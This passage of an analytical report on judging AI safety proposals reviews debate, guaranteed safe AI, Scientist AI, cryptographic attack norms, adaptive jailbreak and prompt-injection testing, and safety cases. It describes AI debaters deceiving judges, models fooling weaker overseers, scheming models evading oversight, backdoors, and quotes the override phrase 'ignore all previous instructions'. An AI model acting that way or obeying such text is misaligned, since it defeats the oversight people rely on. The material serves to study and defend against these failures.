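Suppose a debate is about the total of a ledger with a million entries, and the judge has time to look up only one. The dishonest debater gives a false total. The honest debater asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, so the honest debater picks a wrong half and asks again. After 20 rounds, only one entry is left, and the judge can check it.

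Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with a reasonable amount of time who listens to one untrusted adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence the judge can check quickly. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, such as working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. The judge could not examine every possible game, but only has to follow the one the debaters play.

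"AI Safety via Debate" tested a toy version of its proposal. Two programs argued over which digit an MNIST picture showed by taking turns to reveal pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can detect false evidence, one of the main difficulties of judging a real argument.

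Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI then had people play the debaters, mostly arguing over physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate Update* (2020) describes a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater in the ledger example always knows which half is wrong, but in many real arguments nobody knows where the error is. A dishonest debater can offer a thousand plausible steps, one of them faulty, without knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the fault, and picking a step at random would find it one time in a thousand. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument whose faults nobody can find, because that would also reject sound ones.

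The 2018 theorem could not reveal this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited ability to find the fault. People found the problem without an advanced AI, which is a good reason to demand small experiments even from authors who say the real test must wait.

Theorists have since narrowed the gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even if the opponent has far more. This works when the debaters can lay out the whole task as steps that a person could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it does not have to point to the faulty step. The honest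 side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that tiny errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Finding out whether the arguments people care about are stable will partly require experiments.

Trials with real judges have given mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from debates of a single turn. Longer debates did better in two later studies. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*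 (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without help.

In both story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was having read the text, which they could quote to prove a point. An AI that understands biology better than its judge may have nothing so easy to quote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate consistently beat a single adviser, but when the debaters had no extra text, it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

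*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by playing against itself. The attacking program was trained with less than 14 percent as much computing power and beat KataGo 97 percent of the time. Debaters that learn by arguing with each other could have similar weaknesses, so a reviewer should not assume that strong debaters play almost perfectly. The same article subjectively rates debate as having a high risk of exploitation, because training can reward the main AI for fooling a weaker model that helps oversee it.

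An AI that debates well might still behave differently outside the debate. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also requires evidence that the AI stays honest after deployment and that the people using it can tolerate some mistakes. The proposal therefore gives funders several specific questions worth paying to answer, but it gives officials little basis for relying on debate to control an advanced AI.

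### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof or other certificate that the AI will meet the specification, assuming the world model is right.

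One kind of certificate is a function *V* that gives every possible state of the system a number. For an AI that balances a power grid, a verifier might check that:

- *V* is never negative, and is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout.
- *V* is at most 0.001 in the starting state.
- From every state, the average value of *V* one step later is no higher than its value now.

The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most 0.001, because the average of *V* can never rise above its starting value, and a higher chance of blackout would by itself push that average above 0.001. Finding *V* is hard, but an untrusted AI can do it because a small, trusted program can check the three conditions.

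The last condition depends on the world model, which predicts what happens one step later. Suppose each of two power lines fails on one day in 1,000, and the model treats the failures as independent. The model will predict that both fail on the same day once in a million days. If half of each line's failures come from storms that bring down both, the real figure is about once in 2,000 days. The verifier would still accept a certificate based on the wrong figure, because the mathematics is correct.

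Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof about the physical world can't be stronger than the model and measurements behind it. On this view, the proposal moves most of the risk from the AI to the world model. The problem gets worse as the AI's job gets broader. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has any for how a million people will respond to an assistant's advice.

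Supporters reply that an incomplete world model can still be cautious, giving a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single figure. People can also inspect its assumptions much more easily than the inside of a neural network. Engineers can compare its predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. This is a good answer for a power grid, where sensors report quickly and a backup already exists, but a much weaker one for harms that develop slowly or that nobody thought to measure.

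The evidence for verification itself is stronger. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a programme by the US defense research agency DARPA in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But that software had precise requirements, so the result does not show that anyone can write a good enough model of a hospital.

### Why ARIA changed course

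The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a programme directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, with assurances like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

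In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped a funding call for machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the teams were supposed to develop. Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

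In its revised thesis of May 2026, the programme moved £18 million from this machine-learning work to tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

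ARIA neither tested nor refuted the original gatekeeper idea. A verified firewall would be useful. Success would show that AI agents can produce verified software at a realistic scale, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether a world model can capture the ways a very capable AI might cause harm.

The change exposes assumptions that a technical review of the 2024 plan could easily have missed. The plan needed AI to progress slowly enough for specialist teams to be worth funding, and it needed governments to agree on how to use the result. Funders should ask about such assumptions, because they can make a project fail even if its mathematics is sound. Ammann also names an unresolved assumption. The tools should let people use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

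### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. It could help with research and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The 2026 honest predictor paper formalizes the safety argument for this design.

The Scientist AI design records most text as something somebody said. "The product is safe" becomes "Company X stated that the product is safe", and the AI, called the Predictor, must still assess from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Recording text this way is meant to stop the Predictor from copying human opinions and drives. Training never rewards an answer for its effects, so it should also give the Predictor no incentive to steer events.

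LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55 percent. The system then estimates how likely releasing that answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimate is 30 percent, the system withholds the answer.

A Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would defeat this guardrail, and the main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce one. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

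Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a billion, the probability is at most one in a million when *C* is 1,000, but the theorem guarantees nothing when *C* is a billion. The proof takes a few lines because it assumes that a suitable *C* exists and then adds up the groups. Nobody can directly calculate either number in practice, so the case for trusting the proposal depends almost entirely on the arguments that both are small.

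To illustrate *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is this small only because the calculation does assume it. A Predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason alone. If one Predictor in 1,000 had this flaw, *R* would be at least 0.001, and the theorem would guarantee nothing once *C* reached 1,000.

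The argument that *C* is small rests on training that never rewards steering. One of the paper's toy examples shows a limit of the formal version of this rule. In it, a Predictor's answers push a point left or right along a line. The rule excludes a Predictor that always steers the point to a spot on the right, because that would treat the two sides differently, but it allows one that always steers the point to the middle.

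Small risks can also accumulate. The guardrail checks each answer separately, measuring risk as the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. If the increases added up, 500 answers that each raised this figure by 0.01 would multiply the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any real deployment would need a further argument about the total risk.

The Scientist AI proposal also describes a way to test its premise that *R* is small. Testers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the premise, but finding none could not confirm it, so the case for trusting even a finished Scientist AI would rest partly on argument.

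Researchers can test other parts without advanced AI. The theorem does not cover hostile questions or prompt injection, although LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to lose their effect because the system would record "ignore all previous instructions" only as words that somebody wrote. This defense depends on the component that separates facts from claims, which an attacker would try to trick into treating a claim as a measurement. Researchers could build a rough version of that component with an ordinary language model and invite people to fool it. They could also train a small Predictor on sources that repeat a popular falsehood, then check whether it gives the truth or the popular view. A failure in either test would be informative long before anyone built the full system.

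### What LawZero has built

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff by July 2026 and had not settled on a product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing commercial models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

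In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The funding may be a sensible bet on an important question, but it is not evidence that the design works. In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released Scientist AI model. The experiment on disturbed signals used existing language models and did not test the Predictor.

Lu and Bengio would combine the Predictor with other safeguards. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate software controls and independent checks would also have to allow the patch, and a person could review doubtful cases. A single mistake by the Predictor would then not necessarily cause harm, but nobody has reported testing the combination.

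Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. If LawZero lets outsiders attack them, reviewers can compare at least the guardrail with simpler filters, using the same agents and adaptive attacks.

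## What different communities require before they rely on a design

Most technical communities have norms about what a design needs before people publish it, pay for it or depend on it. Cryptographers probably have the most demanding norms, and alignment forums the least. LawZero can decide whether to let outsiders attack its products, but a team that wants the world to adopt a new cipher has less choice, because cryptographers distrust secret designs.

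### Cryptography: publish, invite attack and wait

Cryptographers assume the attacker knows everything about a design except the secret key. Designers therefore publish the full specification, and others try to break it. A proof helps, though cryptographers disagree about how much, and few would accept one in place of years of attempts to break the design.

The largest recent test of this approach began in December 2016, when the US standards institute, NIST, asked cryptographers to replace the public-key encryption and digital signatures that large quantum computers would break. Such computers, if engineers can build them, would break most of those in use today. Each team had to submit a complete specification, working code and its own analysis of known attacks. NIST posted 69 complete entries in 2017 and let anyone attack them. It chose entries for a second round in January 2019 and published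 the first three standards in August 2024, almost eight years after the call.

Bernstein counted how many of the original entries had failed by November 2023:

| Group | Entries | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Entries still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Entries NIST selected for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

An entry counts as broken if somebody has published an attack on its smallest version that takes less computation than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. Bernstein treated doubtful cases as unbroken, so the true numbers could be higher. Some of these attacks would still need too much computation for anyone to carry out, but attackers demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken entries. Against one entry, SRTPI, an eavesdropper could work faster than the legitimate user after a fraction of a second of preparation.

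Attackers broke 21 entries during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. Other flaws took much longer to find. NIST advanced an entry called SIKE to a fourth round in July 2022, after nearly five years of public scrutiny. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks, one of which broke the smallest version then offered in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

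NIST's experts were also poor at picking entries that would remain unbroken. Of the 48 entries still unbroken after the first round, they kept 10 of the 12 that were later broken and 18 of the 36 that have not been. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than one time in 100. But that calculation treats the failures as independent, and four of the ten were broken by the same line of attack. NIST may have favoured speed over security, or its choice may have drawn attackers to the entries it selected. In the latter case, some of the entries it rejected may be just as weak. Bernstein helped design several entries and has long criticised NIST's process, but the entries and attacks are public, so anyone can check the count.

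Specialists produced most of these designs, and all were fully specified, yet nearly half failed. Ahn's safe-stop protocol would not yet qualify for such a contest. It leaves each deployer to write the policies, label the documents and define the safe state, so there is no finished design to attack.

### What a long survival is worth

HAWK, a signature method in a later NIST competition, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers intended.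 The researcher who directed the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody depended on it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users depend on today while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not the programming, so they had been there all along. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US cybersecurity officials had confirmed three days earlier that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems in current use.

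So when a design has survived for years, its users know that the attackers who tried could not break it, or at least have not admitted to breaking it. They know less about how it will do against better attackers. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries, and that an absence of known attacks is not enough. (Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

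Careful users of cryptography plan for a method to fail. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems so that operators can quickly replace any one of them. An operator who relies on an AI safeguard needs the same kind of plan, and a proposal that describes how to replace its own safeguard deserves some credit.

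CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack is hard to interpret without that information. In Anthropic's first runs against weakened versions of AES, the model reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it several times to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, though the attack was still far from practical. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, a report that a leading model had failed to improve on known attacks would have been accurate, but poor evidence that no better attack existed.

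Successful attacks need checking too. Anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. A funder who pays for an attack on an AI safety design should prefer one that other people can run.

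### Security and machine-learning conferences

Conferences in machine learning and computer security usually want experiments before they publish a new defense. Researchers who specialize in attacks have insisted for years that those experiments include adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a paper about breaking and rebuilding a jailbreak defense, calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models.

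Many papers still don't meet this standard. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, most defenses for language models no longer face strong adaptive attacks before publication. When researchers run an automated search for attacks, they usually take a generic one from earlier work and don't adapt it to their defense. The paper considers this practice worse than how image defenses were tested a decade ago. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also says that many academic evaluations use non-adaptive attacks. These are experts' impressions, so a reviewer shouldn't turn "most" or "many" into a percentage.

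Research on backdoors has a similar problem. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses, found that only a small fraction of papers tested their defense on recent attacks. The five attacks used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier.

Adaptive tests are also rare for designs that enforce rules outside the model, such as CaMeL and Progent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, as of June 2026 nobody had run the same adaptive test on all these systems.

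A conference that requires adaptive testing could receive fewer defense papers, because the testing makes them more work and more likely to end in failure. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards work on defenses too little. It counts the papers cited in surveys of the field. A 2021 survey on speech recognition, for example, cited 39 attack papers and 20 defense papers, but the balance varies a lot, and a 2023 survey of certified defenses cited 162 defense papers and only 19 attack papers. Conferences could limit the drop in defense papers by accepting good papers about defenses that failed, since the next team would learn from them.

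The job of trying to break a new defense falls mainly on its authors. Conference reviewers read the paper and rarely run the code. Several security conferences have volunteers who check that the code works and reproduces the reported results, but they don't try to break the defense. Independent attackers may try after publication if they are interested and the code still runs, but Carlini and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Acceptance at a good conference is therefore weak evidence that a defense is reliable, even when the conference is one of the best, as it was for the image defense Sabre.

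### Safety cases

Safety engineers ask the people who run a dangerous system to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, so the regulator does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous.

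A safety case for the email assistant might start with the claim that, over the next year, the assistant will send no more than one confidential file outside the legal department. That claim depends on three smaller ones: every outgoing file passes through the gate, staff label confidential files correctly, and the gate makes the right decision for each label and address. Each smaller claim has its own supporting evidence, such as a network test for the first and a hand check of 2,000 files for the second. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any step a *defeater*. If someone notices that calendar invitations can carry attachments past the gate, the author must close that route, show that it doesn't matter, or weaken the main claim.

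An unbuilt design can have only the outline of a safety case, because most of the evidence does not exist yet. Safety engineers can still judge it. Britain's nuclear regulator assesses reactor designs before anyone builds them in the country, and a favourable assessment can take several years. Permission to build a reactor does not include permission to run it. But much of the evidence about a reactor design comes from tests on fuel, materials and components, and AI safety proposals rarely have parts that have been tested.

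### The Nimrod's paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had missed this danger when they produced the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005.

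The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for hazards, and preparing the safety case became form-filling. BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, an outside company that was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

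Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. The name matters because someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for reassurance, as someone writing an illustrative scenario does, and is less likely to find a hazard like the hot duct than someone asked to list the risks.

The inquiry also shows that the word "independent" can mean very little. A reviewer who learns that outside experts have approved a proposal should ask what they read, how long they spent on it and what they objected to, because a lack of objections may mean they did not examine the proposal.

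### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A 2026 review shows more clearly what outside experts can do. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

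*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their concerns, to avoid influencing each other. Then they worked out exactly what the case claimed to cover, listed ways a model could cause harm, and compared their list with Google DeepMind's. Two of them checked every step of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team built the strongest arguments it could for the opposite conclusion.

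Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the wording of the claim. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model. Google DeepMind also gave no conditions under which the case would stop being valid, even though developers were working to improve some of the abilities the company said the model lacked.

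The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found little support for this reasoning beyond an intuitive analogy, and offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

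The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that a single accepted change can do enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they are less informative about a model that is trying to get past its overseers. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the gaps may be in the published paper but not in the company's internal work.

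Even so, the review shows that outsiders can find serious problems in a safety argument by reading it carefully and asking what each term covers. They could do the same for an unbuilt proposal. But the review took about four person-months, even though the reviewers praised the document as unusually clear, and most proposals get far less scrutiny.

### NASA's readiness levels

Aerospace engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity using NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. NASA generally rates a system no higher than its least mature critical part. The examples below are approximate because NASA designed the scale for spacecraft.

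| Level | What the level requires | A rough equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | The discovery that models obey text planted in documents |
| 2 | A concept and a use for it | Ahn's safe-stop protocol; Willison's 2023 sketch |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments showing that the key function can work | Tallam's policy engine, run on synthetic cases |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | CaMeL in a simulated workplace |
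| 5–6 | Components, then a prototype, working in realistic conditions | A prototype handling a copy of a company's real mail |
| 7 | A prototype working in the real environment | A trial with a few dozen staff |
| 8–9 | A finished system that passes its final tests, then succeeds in use | A company-wide service with a good record |

An unbuilt proposal is at level 2, however elaborate its formalism, because level 3 requires experiments. A system is also rated at the level of its least mature part. If nobody has built the component that decides which documents are confidential, the whole gate is still at level 2, even if the software that compares an address with a list has been thoroughly tested.

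NASA's Innovative Advanced Concepts programme gives fairly small grants to study technologies at the lowest readiness levels. Before a mission depends on a technology, the agency generally wants it to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review. A level 2 rating is therefore a very good reason not to rely on a design, though it doesn't justify refusing a small grant to study it.

The scale doesn't consider attackers, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. Radiation and cold can destroy a spacecraft, but unlike attackers, they don't adapt to exploit the weakest part of its design. Several of the image defenses that Carlini and others broke had working code and good laboratory results, so they might have earned a level 4. Officials who borrow the scale for AI safety should require an adaptive attack at every level from 3 upwards and report the result next to the level.

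### Alignment forums

Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong, a discussion site where anyone can open an account, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site with a smaller membership. LessWrong's moderators screen new users, but an author doesn't need an experiment, a proof or a referee's approval to publish. Readers vote on posts and dispute them in the comments. An objection can arrive within hours and is usually a counterexample, as in the ELK contest.

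There is a good case for this low bar. Journals often take a year to publish a paper, and they rarely accept half-finished ideas or reports of failure. Barnes and Christiano explained on the Alignment Forum why their own debate proposal had run into a problem, and theorists then worked on it. Willison published the two-model sketch that led to CaMeL on his personal blog. If the field had required attack results before publication, both posts would have appeared much later or not at all. Conventional standards would also exclude nearly all work on systems that nobody can build yet.

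However, nobody on a forum is required to look for flaws in a proposal. Well-known authors get long, expert criticism, while a newcomer's proposal may get three comments or none. Votes show that readers found a post interesting or agreed with it, but few of them will have spent a day looking for a flaw. A highly rated post with no serious objections has therefore met the standard for discussion, and perhaps for a small grant to investigate further. The forums have no standard for relying on a design, and most people who post there would not claim otherwise.

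AI writing tools have put pressure on open publication. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators told authors who use AI that they must add significant value of their own and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. Their rough guideline was to spend at least one minute per 50 words. A 5,000-word proposal would need only 100 minutes, so the guideline can screen out careless posts but can't ensure that a proposal is sound.

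The preprint site arXiv lets computer scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators said they were receiving too many, partly because AI had made such papers easy to write. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so researchers can usually still post a paper proposing a new safety architecture.

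In an unfamiliar proposal, twenty pages of definitions and a tidy diagram used to show a reviewer that somebody had at least worked on the problem for weeks. A language model can now produce them in minutes, so they are much weaker evidence of effort. A record of attempts to break the design is harder to fake, particularly if it names the people who made the attempts and others can repeat them.

### The five standards side by side

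The entries on funding are the loosest, because funders in every field make exceptions for people they trust.

| Community | Enough to publish | Enough to fund | Enough to rely on | Who tries to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | A full specification with a proof or an analysis of known attacks | A promising research plan | Years of public attack, plus a way to replace the method | Rival experts, in public |
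| Security and machine learning | Experiments, ideally with adaptive attacks | A promising research plan | No agreed standard; each company decides | The authors, then outsiders if they are interested |
| Safety engineering | Varies; many safety cases stay private | An early safety argument for the design | A safety case that the regulator or operator accepts for one use | Independent assessors, who must actually read it |
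| Aerospace | A concept and a use for it (level 2) | Level 1 or 2 for a small study | Level 6 before a mission depends on it; level 8 or 9 in service | Test engineers and review boards, but usually no attacker |
| Alignment forums | A clear argument | An interesting idea, even one with known counterexamples | No standard | Any reader, but nobody has to |

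## Combining the evidence into a decision

Proposals often come with a mix of evidence that none of these standards quite covers, such as three scenarios, a proof with unchecked assumptions and a review by two outsiders. A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence, as doctors and forensic scientists do. The result will be rough because most of the inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows which guesses matter and which test is most worth running.

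### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If a proposal has a 10 percent chance of being sound, meaning it would satisfy its precisely stated claim, the odds are 1 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 3 to 1 are 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the proposal is sound, divided by the probability of seeing it if the proposal is unsound. As the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* explains, updating on the evidence takes one multiplication:

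new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 80 percent of sound designs would pass some test, and so would 20 percent of unsound ones. Passing multiplies the odds that a design is sound by 80/20, or 4, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. Counting 1,000 designs with the same starting odds gives the same answer, since 80 of the 100 sound ones pass and so do 180 of the 900 unsound ones, and 80 out of 260 is about 31 percent. A design that passes this fairly good test is still probably unsound because unsound designs were so common to begin with.

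### A ratio from the NIST competition

Few fields have records good enough to calculate a ratio from, but Bernstein's count of the post-quantum entries is good enough. Of the 33 entries known to be broken, 12 survived the first round, a rate of 12/33. A sound entry was certain to survive because it had no flaw to find. A sound entry was therefore 33/12, or 2.75, times as likely as a broken one to survive the first round.

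If the other 36 entries are all sound, the starting odds were 36 to 33. Multiplying by 2.75 gives 3 to 1, so an entry that survived the first round had a 75 percent chance of being sound.

The ratio of 2.75 is an upper limit, because some of the 36 entries counted as sound probably have flaws that nobody has found or published, and all 36 survived the first round. If ten of them do, only 26 entries are sound and 43 are unsound, and 22 of the unsound ones survived. The ratio then drops to 43/22, or about 1.95, and a survivor's chance of being sound drops to 26 in 48, or 54 percent.

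Even the favorable figure is lower than many people would have guessed. Bernstein tested the idea that at least 90 percent of entries that survive a round of public review are secure. If that were true, and the entries failed independently, the chance of 12 or more failures among the 48 survivors would be about 1 in 450.

### Scoring an invented proposal

The example below is a proposed gate to stop an email assistant from leaking confidential files. Every input is an assumption, including the simplification that sound designs always produce the evidence in the first column. Each ratio is therefore 1 divided by the share of unsound designs that would also produce that evidence.

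| Evidence | Assumed share of unsound designs that would have it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.11 (1 to 9) | 10% |
| The proposer's scenarios | 95% | 1.05 | 0.12 | 10.4% |
| A proof with unchecked assumptions | 50% | 2 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Survived an independent attack on paper | 33% | 3 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Survived a strong adaptive attack | 10% | 10 | 7.0 | 87.5% |

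Even with all the evidence a proposal can have before anyone builds it, this one is still more likely to be unsound than sound. Surviving the adaptive attack makes it more likely to be sound than unsound.

The ratio of 3 for the attack on paper is generous, because it is right only if the attackers would find a fatal flaw in two-thirds of unsound designs. In the first round of the NIST competition, which lasted more than a year, the world's cryptographers broke 21 of the 33 entries now known to be broken, or 64 percent, and they had working code as well as documents. For two outsiders who spend two weeks on a proposal, the ratio should probably be closer to 1.5, which would lower the last two probabilities to 26 and 78 percent.

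The ratio of 10 is also hard to reach. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an invented example of a test campaign that would find harm in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio in favour of safety is 90/10, or 9. But if it would also find harm in 85 percent of acceptable systems, the ratio is only 15/10, or 1.5. A high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative unless acceptable systems usually pass it. Testers can estimate the 90 percent figure by attacking systems they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

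A static test can provide strong evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur considers a clean result on 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely from a model that misbehaves once in 200 prompts as from one that misbehaves once in 100, but only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of once in 2,000 as at once in 1,000. Both figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what the model will meet in use, and an attacker who has read about the gate would deliberately use prompts unlike those in the test.

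### How the starting probability changes the answer

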